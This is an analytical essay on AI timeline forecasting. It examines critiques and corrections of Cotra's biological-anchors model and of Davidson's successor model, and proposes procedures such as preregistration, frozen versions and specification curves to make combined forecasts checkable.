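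Cotra herself raised the objection that she had moved with the opinion around her. Very short timelines had become much more common on the forums she read, and most of her social group had accepted them at a gut level. She constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although she believed that most economists and machine-learning researchers would have said they were too short. She also noticed pressure against a large revision, since it would make her original report look less reasonable. By the Bayesian standard, a forecaster who knows that such pressure is holding them back can foresee their next revision and should make it now.

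The best reply is that Cotra published her reasons, so someone who distrusts her motives can still check them, for example by looking up what large companies pay for chips. This reply is less convincing for the reflection, because social pressure works partly by determining which arguments a person hears and pursues. Cotra credited discussions with colleagues for three of her top four reasons, and her published list can't include arguments that nobody raised with her.

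A forecaster can also revise too far when several weak reasons point the same way. Seven independent reasons would need an average likelihood ratio of only 1.17 each to reach a combined ratio of 3. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Cotra didn't publish a ratio for each reason, so we can't tell whether she overreacted. Her 2040 date is probably a better statement of her views than 2050 was, but the new data behind it were modest.

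### Other people's inputs in the same model

A forecaster can't easily adjust inputs to fit a date when other people supply them. The superforecasters whose answers moved the median of Cotra's model from 2050 to about 2090 were among 169 people whom the Forecasting Research Institute asked about many risks to humanity between June and October 2022, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Several of the questions happened to match inputs to her model. The table compares her values with the superforecasters' median answers:

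| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that a dollar buys | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, raised to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in her update | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Algorithms double in efficiency every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

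The tournament had no question about how much computation transformative AI would need, so Cotra's anchors and weights did not change. The probability that a developer could afford the training run by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%.

The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but her model limits how much this helps. It caps algorithmic improvement at a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor, and at the superforecasters' rate algorithms reach that cap in 16 years. After that, growth depends only on prices and spending. On the superforecasters' figures, together these double the available computation every 2.8 years, compared with every 1.25 years on Cotra's until spending reaches its ceiling.

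Part of the forty-year difference comes from slight differences in the questions rather than from disagreement. The tournament's question about chips used the retail price, while Cotra's updated figure allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Its question about algorithms concerned image recognition, a narrow task on which she would expect faster progress than on transformative AI. The new inputs were independent, but at least one was too low, because by 2023 a training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024.

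Hadshar later went through the arguments on both sides and chose her own values, which gave about 53% by 2050. So three sets of inputs, with the same anchors and weights, gave 20%, 46% and 53%. She said she wouldn't base much on middling results like these, but would have updated if it had been very hard to make the model produce a significant chance of AI this century. That is a reasonable way to use a model with so many adjustable inputs, because a result that holds under nearly every defensible choice of inputs can't be due to any one choice.

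### Did the intuition come first?

Daniel Kokotajlo got a median of about 2030 from Cotra's spreadsheet and said that the model had changed his intuitions. Yudkowsky suspected that the intuition came first. He argued that if the same method could give 2030 or 2050 equally well, then hunting for parameters one likes "doesn't sound like good methodology". Kokotajlo agreed that intuition played a central role in his forecasts and promised to say so more loudly in future.

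Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky disagree partly about what the model is for. Kokotajlo had earlier praised Cotra's framework as the best starting point for anyone's timeline, comparing it to a climate model. He thought it made only a few, very plausible assumptions, so someone who believed data was the bottleneck could still use it by changing the inputs. Yudkowsky sees that flexibility as the problem, because a model that assumes so little can't narrow down the date much. Both are right, since the framework helps people find out which input they disagree about, but its output doesn't support 2030 unless there are separate grounds for the inputs that produced that date.

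*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* sides with Yudkowsky on the method. It says that Kokotajlo improved the forecast mainly by throwing out the biological anchors and estimating the computation needed himself, which is the hard part of the problem. Another participant in the exchange defended Cotra by asking whether people who, like her, move substantially in the right direction within two years can really be hopelessly biased. Her willingness to revise counts in her favour, but it is better evidence about her honesty than about the method, since most of her reasons for revising didn't come from running the model.

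A dated record would be better evidence than memory. If Kokotajlo had written down 2030 before opening the spreadsheet, Yudkowsky's account would be more likely, but if he had written 2045, the model probably did change his estimate. Lifland left something like this record. In December 2024 he moved his median for artificial general intelligence to 2032, partly because early versions of his model gave earlier dates than he had expected. The following April, two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he kept his own at 2030 because the model might be wrong or missing something. Readers can see the model's result and his opinion separately, which they couldn't have done if he had adjusted the model until it gave 2030.

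### Structured elicitation and Cooke's method

In structured elicitation, experts give numerical estimates under rules set in advance. They usually answer alone, exchange reasons, and then answer again. The tournament roughly followed this format, with teams that argued in writing and summarised their reasons. Because an organiser sets the questions and the deadline, a forecaster has less freedom to revise only when the result is unwelcome.

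Rules for revising estimates don't remove the noise in them. In the tournament's closing survey, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. For the same event by 2100, the median was 3%, although a later deadline can't make the event less likely. The experts gave 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Two wordings of nearly the same question produced a difference that might have looked like an update in a published timeline.

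Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, weights experts by their record. The experts first answer a set of seed questions, usually about ten, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. For each, they give a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The analyst then computes

weight ∝ calibration × information

Information is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. Calibration is a p-value, the probability that an expert whose ranges contained the true answer as often as stated would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. With ten seed questions, such an expert would miss five or more about once in 600 times, so an expert who misses that many gets almost no weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get none.

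The seed questions determine these weights, so the analyst can't set them freely. The weights can still overfit, because there are only ten answers and the analyst usually chooses the cutoff that makes the combined forecast score best on the same questions. In 2008 Robert Clemen tested the method out of sample on 14 earlier studies, leaving out one seed question at a time and predicting it with weights from the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of the 14, but if the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in five. Cooke replied that this test is biased against his method. Leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just when the analyst uses that weight to predict the question.

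In a larger test published in 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke used about 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to check them, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by luck less than one time in a thousand. Cooke has an interest in the result, but it is fairly strong evidence that the weights hold up on new questions of the same kind. The result also differs from much of the evidence on combining economic forecasts, perhaps because experts differ more in how well they judge their own uncertainty than economic models differ in accuracy.

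AI forecasters could use this method for chip prices or training costs, which can be checked within a few years. For transformative AI, they have no seed questions that closely resemble the target. The tournament's short-term questions are the nearest substitute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025. Weighting by that record would give the two groups roughly equal weight, even though the experts' median probability of explosive growth by 2070 was over four times the superforecasters'. Individual forecasters may differ more in accuracy, but their short-term record might be a poor guide to their accuracy about 2070.

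## Does correcting the inputs in hindsight vindicate the biological-anchors model?

Nobody can check Cotra's anchors until transformative AI arrives. But her forecast also depended on how fast computing budgets would grow and algorithms would improve, and researchers have since measured both rates for the first half of the 2020s. A successor to her model uses the measured rates and also replaces her biology-based training requirement. It puts full automation of the economy in about 2030. In February 2026 Scott Alexander concluded that Cotra's model had been sound and that one bad input had made its date wrong. The measured rates support part of that conclusion, but the replacement of the biology-based requirement weakens it.

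### A successor model and its report card

Tom Davidson published the successor, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, in 2023 at Open Philanthropy. It keeps Cotra's basic calculation and takes the training requirement mostly from her report. It also adds feedback, with developers spending faster as powerful AI comes closer, and AI that can do some research tasks speeding up work on chips and algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as one that can readily do 20% of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, his version moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

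In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander extended the comparison to Cotra's. Physical computation for the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year and algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. Cotra's and Davidson's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, though they ignored the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was on algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year when the actual rate was 200%.

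Alexander puts the growth they expected in effective compute at 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude, which is roughly the distance from the largest model of 2020 to Cotra's middle anchor, take

12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

and at 10.7-fold a year they take about 12. The expected rate was probably lower still, since 3.6 is also Alexander's figure for the measured growth in physical computation alone. Crox calculated about 2.5-fold a year for Davidson's model, and Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 give the same figure. At 2.5-fold a year, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years.

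Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The computation needed to match the oldest model had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra then chose slower rates, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a transformative AI that nobody has built. That adjustment accounts for about a third of the error. The rest came from relying on image recognition, which is an easy task by the standards of frontier AI. Alexander says efficiency has improved much faster in frontier AI. Cotra had warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

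### How the date reached 2030

Epoch AI's numbers alone move the forecast of Davidson's model only to late 2034, not to 2030 as Alexander writes. The 2030 forecast also depends on Crox lowering the training requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², both counted with 2022 algorithms.

| Inputs to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | Late 2034 |
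| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |
| Both, averaged over three scenarios | 2030 |

The three scenarios put full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. The later two assume that growth will slow down.

Crox based the new requirement on his estimate that the best models of late 2024, trained with about 10²⁷ effective operations, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective operations than automating 1% of them. Going from 2.5% to all tasks therefore takes a little over five orders of magnitude more, which brings the requirement to 2 × 10³² effective operations. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data, and thought anything from 1% to 10% was possible.

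Replacing an assumed growth rate with an independent measurement provides stronger evidence than re-weighting anchors by judgement, because the person making the correction can't choose the number. The lower requirement, however, is another judgement, made when many people already thought powerful AI was only a few years away, and it isn't based on brains or evolution. So the 2030 result doesn't vindicate the biological anchors in particular. Using measured growth but keeping the biological requirement, Davidson's model gives a date in the mid-2030s.

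### Did one input ruin the date?

Alexander's defence of Cotra covers more than her forecast date. She expected AI to improve by scaling up existing methods, and progress to be smooth enough to measure in effective compute. He thinks both expectations have mostly proved correct, and that correcting only her estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast very close to current ones.

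That last claim depends on an input he doesn't mention, the 1,000-fold cap that Cotra put on algorithmic gains for her medium-horizon anchor. At threefold a year, algorithms reach the cap in just over six years and then stop contributing. Her own slower rate also reached it by this anchor's median date, so reaching it sooner hardly helps:

| Medium-horizon anchor | Median date |
|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 values | 2045 |
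| Algorithms improve threefold a year, cap kept | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, no cap | 2032 |

Removing the cap on algorithmic progress without raising the rate would change little either, so both inputs had to be wrong to change the forecast much. Only the rate has been shown to be wrong so far. Six years of threefold annual gains multiply to 729, which is still below the cap of 1,000. It is reasonable to expect algorithms to pass the cap, but on these figures they have not yet done so.

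Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis might have caught the problem, and cites Hobbhahn's complaint that the model used single values for halving times instead of distributions. He is probably right, because a range for both the rate and the cap would have put more probability on early dates, which Cotra gave less than 10%.

### The case against

The LessWrong reply that sided with Yudkowsky's criticism of the method makes a more basic objection, that the anchors have no connection to the question. Multiplying rough guesses works well if each is off by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel. Five such guesses typically give an answer within a factor of about five. But if one guess is unrelated to the quantity it stands for, the product is useless, and averaging it with better guesses only hides the problem. The reply's example is the evolution anchor, over 90% of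 which is the nervous activity of nematode worms.

The evolution anchor is easy to criticize, but it hardly affects Cotra's median. The objection matters more for the medium-horizon anchor, which mostly determines the median and has not been tested against later data. Measurements of compute growth show how quickly developers are scaling up, but not how much compute they would need to train transformative AI.

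Only the lifetime anchor has faced something like a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Multiplying by 729 for better algorithms gives about 7 × 10²⁸, which is above the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸. AI is not yet transformative, so this counts against the lifetime anchor, but Cotra gave it only 5% weight. Alexander also thinks the shortest of her horizon anchors has been ruled out, because METR's time horizons are now far longer than seconds. But METR's horizons are lengths of tasks, while Cotra's are waits for feedback in training, so METR's results are only loose evidence about her anchors.

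The reply's scaling objection is about test-time computation, which means letting a model work longer on each question. The reply estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, much of the recent improvement came from something Cotra's model didn't track. A commenter answered that letting a model work longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace bigger training runs for long. Alexander thinks the effect is too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude.

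One can also count test-time computation as algorithmic progress, which keeps the model's structure intact. But "algorithmic progress" then means any improvement that didn't come from a larger training run, and a term that broad can be made to fit almost any history. The broader definition also raises the measured rate of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth in effective compute at over tenfold a year from the main stage of training, but over thirtyfold when it adds an informal estimate by Anthropic of gains from later stages. At thirtyfold a year, twelve orders of magnitude take about eight years.

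Finally, the reply argues that a forecast should be judged by its result, and that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky right. The principle is sound, but there is no result yet. Alexander is pleased that 2030 "matches the current vibes", and the reply treats much the same opinions as a refutation of 2050. Those opinions aren't independent of the model, since Kokotajlo and others have built forecasts on Cotra's framework. Even if transformative AI arrives early, that won't settle the argument about method, because Yudkowsky expected researchers to find a new approach before the existing one could succeed, and Alexander points out that so far they haven't needed one.

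### What a fair test would correct

People looked for errors in Cotra's model because its date had come to look late, and correcting the errors they found mostly moved the date earlier. Someone who thought the date was too early could have started with corrections that delay it. For example, if the largest training run of 2025 was closer to 10²⁶ operations than the 4 × 10²⁶ she had assumed, correcting that input delays the date by about seven months at the measured growth rate, or by a year and a half at the rate she expected. Her own 2022 revision also corrected the amount of training data, which moved the date later.

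A fair test would fix the list of corrections before anyone calculated a date. It would be natural to begin with the current size of the largest training run and the current efficiency of algorithms compared with 2020, since errors there are already visible. Growth rates would come next, followed by the cap on algorithmic progress and the ceiling on spending, because a growth rate measured over a few years doesn't show how long it will last. The anchors and their weights should stay as they were in 2020, since nobody has measured them. Anyone who wants to change the training requirement, as Crox did, can do so last and report the effect separately.

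For the medium-horizon anchor, the first two steps start from 10²⁶ operations in mid-2026 and six years of threefold gains, which leaves 5.6 of the original orders of magnitude. Covering them at 10.7-fold a year takes 5.4 years, so the median requirement becomes affordable in about 2032 if no cap or ceiling prevents it. This matches the date in the table above because the smaller starting point and the faster growth in physical computation happen to cancel out.

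### Other estimates of algorithmic progress

The threefold figure has some support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between threefold and fourfold a year, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a 2025 study that used falling prices. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a range of twofold to sixfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates only 2.1-fold.

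Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The error bars of the studies it reviews range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a median of 16-fold, and its author expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

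Repeating the calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, with physical computation growing 3.6-fold a year and no caps, gives:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Median requirement affordable |
|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 2034 |
| 3-fold | 2032 |
| 6-fold | 2029 |
| 10-fold | 2028 |
| 16-fold | 2027 |
| 60-fold | 2025 |

Rates from three- to tenfold a year leave the date within about two years of 2030, which gives Alexander's claim some support if the anchor is right. The highest rates are a problem for the model. At sixtyfold a year, developers would already have passed the requirement, so either those rates don't apply to frontier training or the anchor is too low.

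Even tenfold growth a year has this effect on the anchors that require less compute, because it implies that developers have reached about 10³² effective operations, ten times the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor. A forecaster who adopts the faster rate should therefore also move weight from the short-horizon anchor to those that require more compute, which makes the date later again.

There is good reason to doubt that the highest rates apply at the frontier. MIRI's figure concerns catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation needed to reach an ability falls once some model already has it. Developers can make this kind of progress by distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, but they can't distil a transformative AI before one exists. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an older model's abilities with 3% of the training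 computation.

Even the moderate rates may not continue if spending slows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more in larger training runs. Switching to the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 for training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 26 for runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. The gains that don't depend on scale come to about 2.6-fold over roughly a decade, or less than 10% a year. Cotra's formula multiplies computation by algorithmic efficiency as if they grew independently. If most of the efficiency comes from scale, a ceiling on budgets would slow both, and anchors that developers hadn't yet reached would be much further away than 10.7-fold growth suggests.

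This finding is uncertain too. The experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ operations, and the results for modern training runs are extrapolated from there by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points out that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, which better data would explain more easily than gains from scale would.

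## Which procedures would make a combined forecast checkable?

A review of Cotra's model would be fairer if the reviewers decided which corrections to make before calculating a date. Forecasters can likewise record their choices from the start, so that others can later check whether the forecast was right and whether anyone adjusted it along the way. These procedures take little work compared with building a model, but each has a drawback, and published AI timelines follow some much more than others.

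### Fixing the choices before looking

To preregister a combined forecast, the forecaster publishes the yardsticks, weights, curve and threshold before looking at the newest models' scores. Those scores then can't influence the choices, which removes most forking paths. However, a preregistered choice may soon look foolish, for example if a benchmark turns out to have faulty answer keys. A plan can also be incomplete, as Zhu's was because it set thresholds but no prediction method.

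The plan should include the rule for grading the forecast. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with dated numerical predictions. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure combines categories of prediction, whereas the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred categories because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computation, which it considers less central. This reason is sensible, but it would be more convincing if the group had published the grading rule with the scenario.

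In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70–90%, after removing some old predictions about benchmarks and computation. These presumably included a prediction that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score reached only 74.5%, so removing that prediction would raise the average. The group calculates that a pace of 75% implies an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% implies one in early 2028.

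### Frozen versions and dated reasons

A frozen version is a dated copy of the whole forecast, including its data and code, that nobody edits afterwards. It prevents quiet revisions and has few drawbacks beyond some embarrassment for the forecaster. AI Futures Project found that 80% time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in its April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in its published graph. The graph contained an error, so someone who had only the graph would have graded the wrong prediction.

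The frozen copy should also name the statistic it reports. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), AI Futures Project criticizes several newspapers for comparing the most likely year in its old forecast with a median from its new one, which made the move to later dates look bigger than it was.

The group stores dated forecasts online, which made it possible to check one within three months. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold by November. METR's study of Anthropic then found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that these figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly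 an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers, in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of one before 2029.

The model probably missed something, but METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At 1.3 times, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold.

A change log records the date and reason for every revision, which forecasters may otherwise forget. Lifland's log of his median forecast for artificial general intelligence starts at 2060 in 2021. He moved it to 2050 in July 2022 because he had underestimated progress on two benchmarks, then to 2038 by January 2024 and 2035 by the middle of that year. He says he has forgotten exactly why he made the last two changes, so 15 years of the 25-year shift have no firm explanation. By April 2026, AI Futures Project was listing numbered reasons at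 the time of each change. It didn't give each reason's separate effect on the date, though, so readers had to work out how much the lowered threshold contributed.

Surveys can keep the question fixed instead of the model. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes it as tracking views every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, the first to repeat a question from the opening wave of summer 2025. If the wording and the panel stay the same, different answers mean that panelists have changed their minds.

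Publishing the exact wording of questions also helps outsiders find mistakes. One Forecasting Research Institute question asked what share of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, and the Institute revised it after readers pointed out the difference.

### Withholding the latest period

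A backtest that withholds the last twelve months of scores exposes weights or curves that suit only older models. Because the field changes so quickly, the withheld scores are also the most informative, so the forecaster should refit with all the data after the test. The test works only once, because someone who changes the weights after a poor result and tries again has made the withheld year part of the fit.

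Anyone who followed AI news in 2026 will also tend to choose benchmarks and curves that suit 2026, even if they never open the withheld scores. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a similar reason to distrust claims that AI systems beat superforecasters on questions with known answers, which is that many of the papers acknowledge problems with leaked information. Predictions about the future avoid both problems.

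### Simple forecasts for comparison

Publishing an equal-weight version beside the main forecast takes little extra work and shows whether the chosen weights improve the forecast. Forecasters can also compare their forecast with two simpler ones, that nothing will change and that the current trend will continue.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the tournament questions that had resolved, individual forecasters did no better than predicting "no change" or extending the trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat "no change", but none that it beat the trend. These two rules were hard to beat partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. AI benchmarks move faster, and on four AI questions the superforecasters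 gave the actual outcomes an average probability of only 9.7%.

### Every reasonable version, and the number tried

A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of choices. A specification curve plots the results in order and marks which choices produced each one. Together they prevent a forecaster from showing only the most striking date, and they show which choices matter. They also require extra work and a new judgement about what counts as reasonable. Readers may mistake the share of specifications that give a date for that date's probability, but anybody can raise the share by adding near-copies of a favourite specification.

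Lifland and colleagues partly did this in November, when they published dates for the superhuman AI researcher from several methods. The earliest, February 2027, came from their main model after they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's speed-up estimate. The latest, mid-2028, came from extrapolating what employees say about how much AI speeds up their work. The February 2027 date needs some caution because fewer than 4% of even Kokotajlo's simulated futures had reached a speed-up that large, so it depends on a part of the model that the forecasters had thought unlikely to matter.

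Forecasters should also publish the number of specifications they ran, because formal corrections for multiple testing require it. A script that saves every run can count them with almost no extra work.

### Scoring predictions that come due

Other people can grade a forecaster's near-term predictions within a year or so if the predictions are clear. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 as mostly false, but notes that it is difficult to evaluate. Aidan McLau's prediction is easier to grade, because he gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and none did. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. His score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 he would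 have got by answering 50%. A reader can learn little about a forecaster from one question, but may learn a good deal from an average over many.

The largest recent exercise of this kind is a survey in which 421 people, mostly readers of the AI Digest newsletter and its posts, predicted AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

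| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
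| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, but the near-perfect one for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3's scores while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, and these errors roughly cancelled.

The last column is weaker evidence than several hundred ranges would suggest. All the ranges for one question are checked against the same result, so they tend to contain it or miss it together. The table therefore has only six tests of whether people know how uncertain they are.

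The tests also changed. A July 2025 update altered most of OSWorld's tasks, and Epoch AI later raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, so the 86% may refer to the older figure. The RE-Bench result used only five of the seven tasks. A plan should therefore specify the version of each benchmark and whose measurement counts.

Grading is also slow. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed 111 questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, of which only 69 had a clear answer by June 2023. AI Futures Project announced a new survey in January 2026, covering benchmarks, revenue, the speed-up from AI and public opinion, but nobody can grade all its forecasts until the year ends.

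### A two-page plan

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to do most short freelance jobs. The benchmarks and numbers in this example are invented. Each year an outside panel sets 100 new jobs and reports at the end of November what share the best AI completed. The first result, in 2025, was 12%. One result can't show a trend, so the forecaster plans to take the growth rate from five benchmarks with longer records, and dates the plan 1 November 2026, before the panel's second report.

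The plan converts every score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because percentages flatten out near 0 and 100%. It assumes that the panel's result will rise, in log-odds, as fast as the weighted average of the benchmarks.

| Item | What the forecaster commits to |
|---|---|
| Event | The best AI completes at least 80% of the panel's jobs |
| Weights | Office projects 40%; coding, computer use, mathematics and research engineering 15% each |
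| Curve and window | Steady growth in log-odds, fitted to two years of scores |
| Held-out year | Fit to scores up to November 2025 and predict the panel's 2026 result, then refit to all scores |
| Comparisons | Equal weights, and no change |
| Saturated benchmarks | A benchmark leaves when the best score reaches 90% of its sound questions. A named reserve takes its weight if it has two years of scores; otherwise the remaining benchmarks share the weight in proportion |
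| Other specifications | Two sets of weights, windows of two and three years, and events at 70%, 80% and 90%, making 12 in all |
| Number of tries | A script saves every run, and the forecaster publishes the total |
| Revision | Every November, or sooner with a stated reason. Each change gets a new version number and its separate effect on the date. Old versions keep running for three years |

In the two years to November 2025, scores measured in log-odds rose by 0.8 a year on office projects, 1.0 on research engineering, 1.2 on coding, 1.4 on computer use and 1.6 on mathematics. The average rise is 1.10 with the plan's weights and 1.20 with equal weights. Starting from 12%, the plan's forecast is that the panel will report 29% in November 2026. The forecast would be 31% with equal weights and 12% if scores didn't change.

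Suppose the panel reports 36%. Then both weighted forecasts were too low, but far closer than a forecast of no change. With only 100 jobs, the result has a standard error of about 5 points, so it can't show which weights were better.

Suppose that refitting to all the scores raises the plan's growth rate to 1.20. The gap between 36% and 80% is 1.96 in log-odds, so the wait is 1.96/1.20, or about 1.6 years, and the main forecast is July 2028. The forecaster publishes it with the other eleven, which use growth rates of 1.28 for equal weights over two years, and 1.05 and 1.00 for equal and chosen weights over three:

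| Weights and window | 70% of jobs | 80% of jobs | 90% of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, two years | January 2028 | June 2028 | January 2029 |
| Plan's, two years | February 2028 | July 2028 | March 2029 |
| Equal, three years | April 2028 | October 2028 | July 2029 |
| Plan's, three years | May 2028 | November 2028 | September 2029 |

Changing the weights moves the date by one or two months, and changing the window moves it by three to six. Raising the event's threshold from 70% to 90% moves it by a year or more. The forecaster should therefore put more effort into defending the 80% threshold than the extra weight on office projects. The plan also includes a prediction of 65% for the panel's next report in November 2027, which nobody can have tuned to the result.

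### When benchmarks saturate

Benchmarks can saturate within a year, so a frozen plan may soon depend on tests that can no longer measure progress, and better tests may appear. *AI 2027* contains no predictions for most of the benchmarks that AI Futures Project later considered most important, because those benchmarks didn't exist yet.

When a forecast's benchmarks change, forecasters can keep running the old version beside the new one. Suppose the mathematics benchmark had saturated in November 2025 with no reserve ready. The equal-weight growth rate would have fallen from 1.20 to 1.10, moving the forecast date three months later even though AI hadn't slowed down. The old version would keep the last growth rate measured for mathematics, so readers could compare the two dates and see that the three months come from the change of benchmarks. Both versions would also predict the panel's next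 result, so readers could compare their accuracy over time.

This takes extra work, and it lets the forecaster quote whichever version looks better at the time. The forecaster should therefore state in the plan, in advance, that the newest version is the main forecast.

Scheduled revisions might also make forecasters slow to update. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi complains that many of the people who changed their timelines after METR's report should have done so months earlier, and he has a point, since AI companies had already described their faster pace. Forecasters who freeze a forecast can still update early by publishing a new version and leaving the old one unchanged.

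### Short-term accuracy and a distant threshold

In the worked plan, a forecaster who sets the event at 70% and one who sets it at 90% both predict 65% for November 2027. Their dates for the event are thirteen months apart, but because they predict the same score, the panel's result can't support one date over the other. The panel also can't settle a disagreement about whether doing freelance jobs would transform the economy at all.

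The 2025 survey had a similar result. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group predicted benchmark scores slightly more accurately, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about when AI will reach that level, because some think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work.

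In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. Accuracy on one kind of question may not carry over to another either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, but that about a year ago they did significantly worse on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

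A poor short-term record can still count against a timeline. A forecaster who badly misjudges next year's growth has probably misjudged the date too, unless an error in the threshold offsets the error in growth. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to use them to check whether people who predict well over five to eight years have different long-term views.
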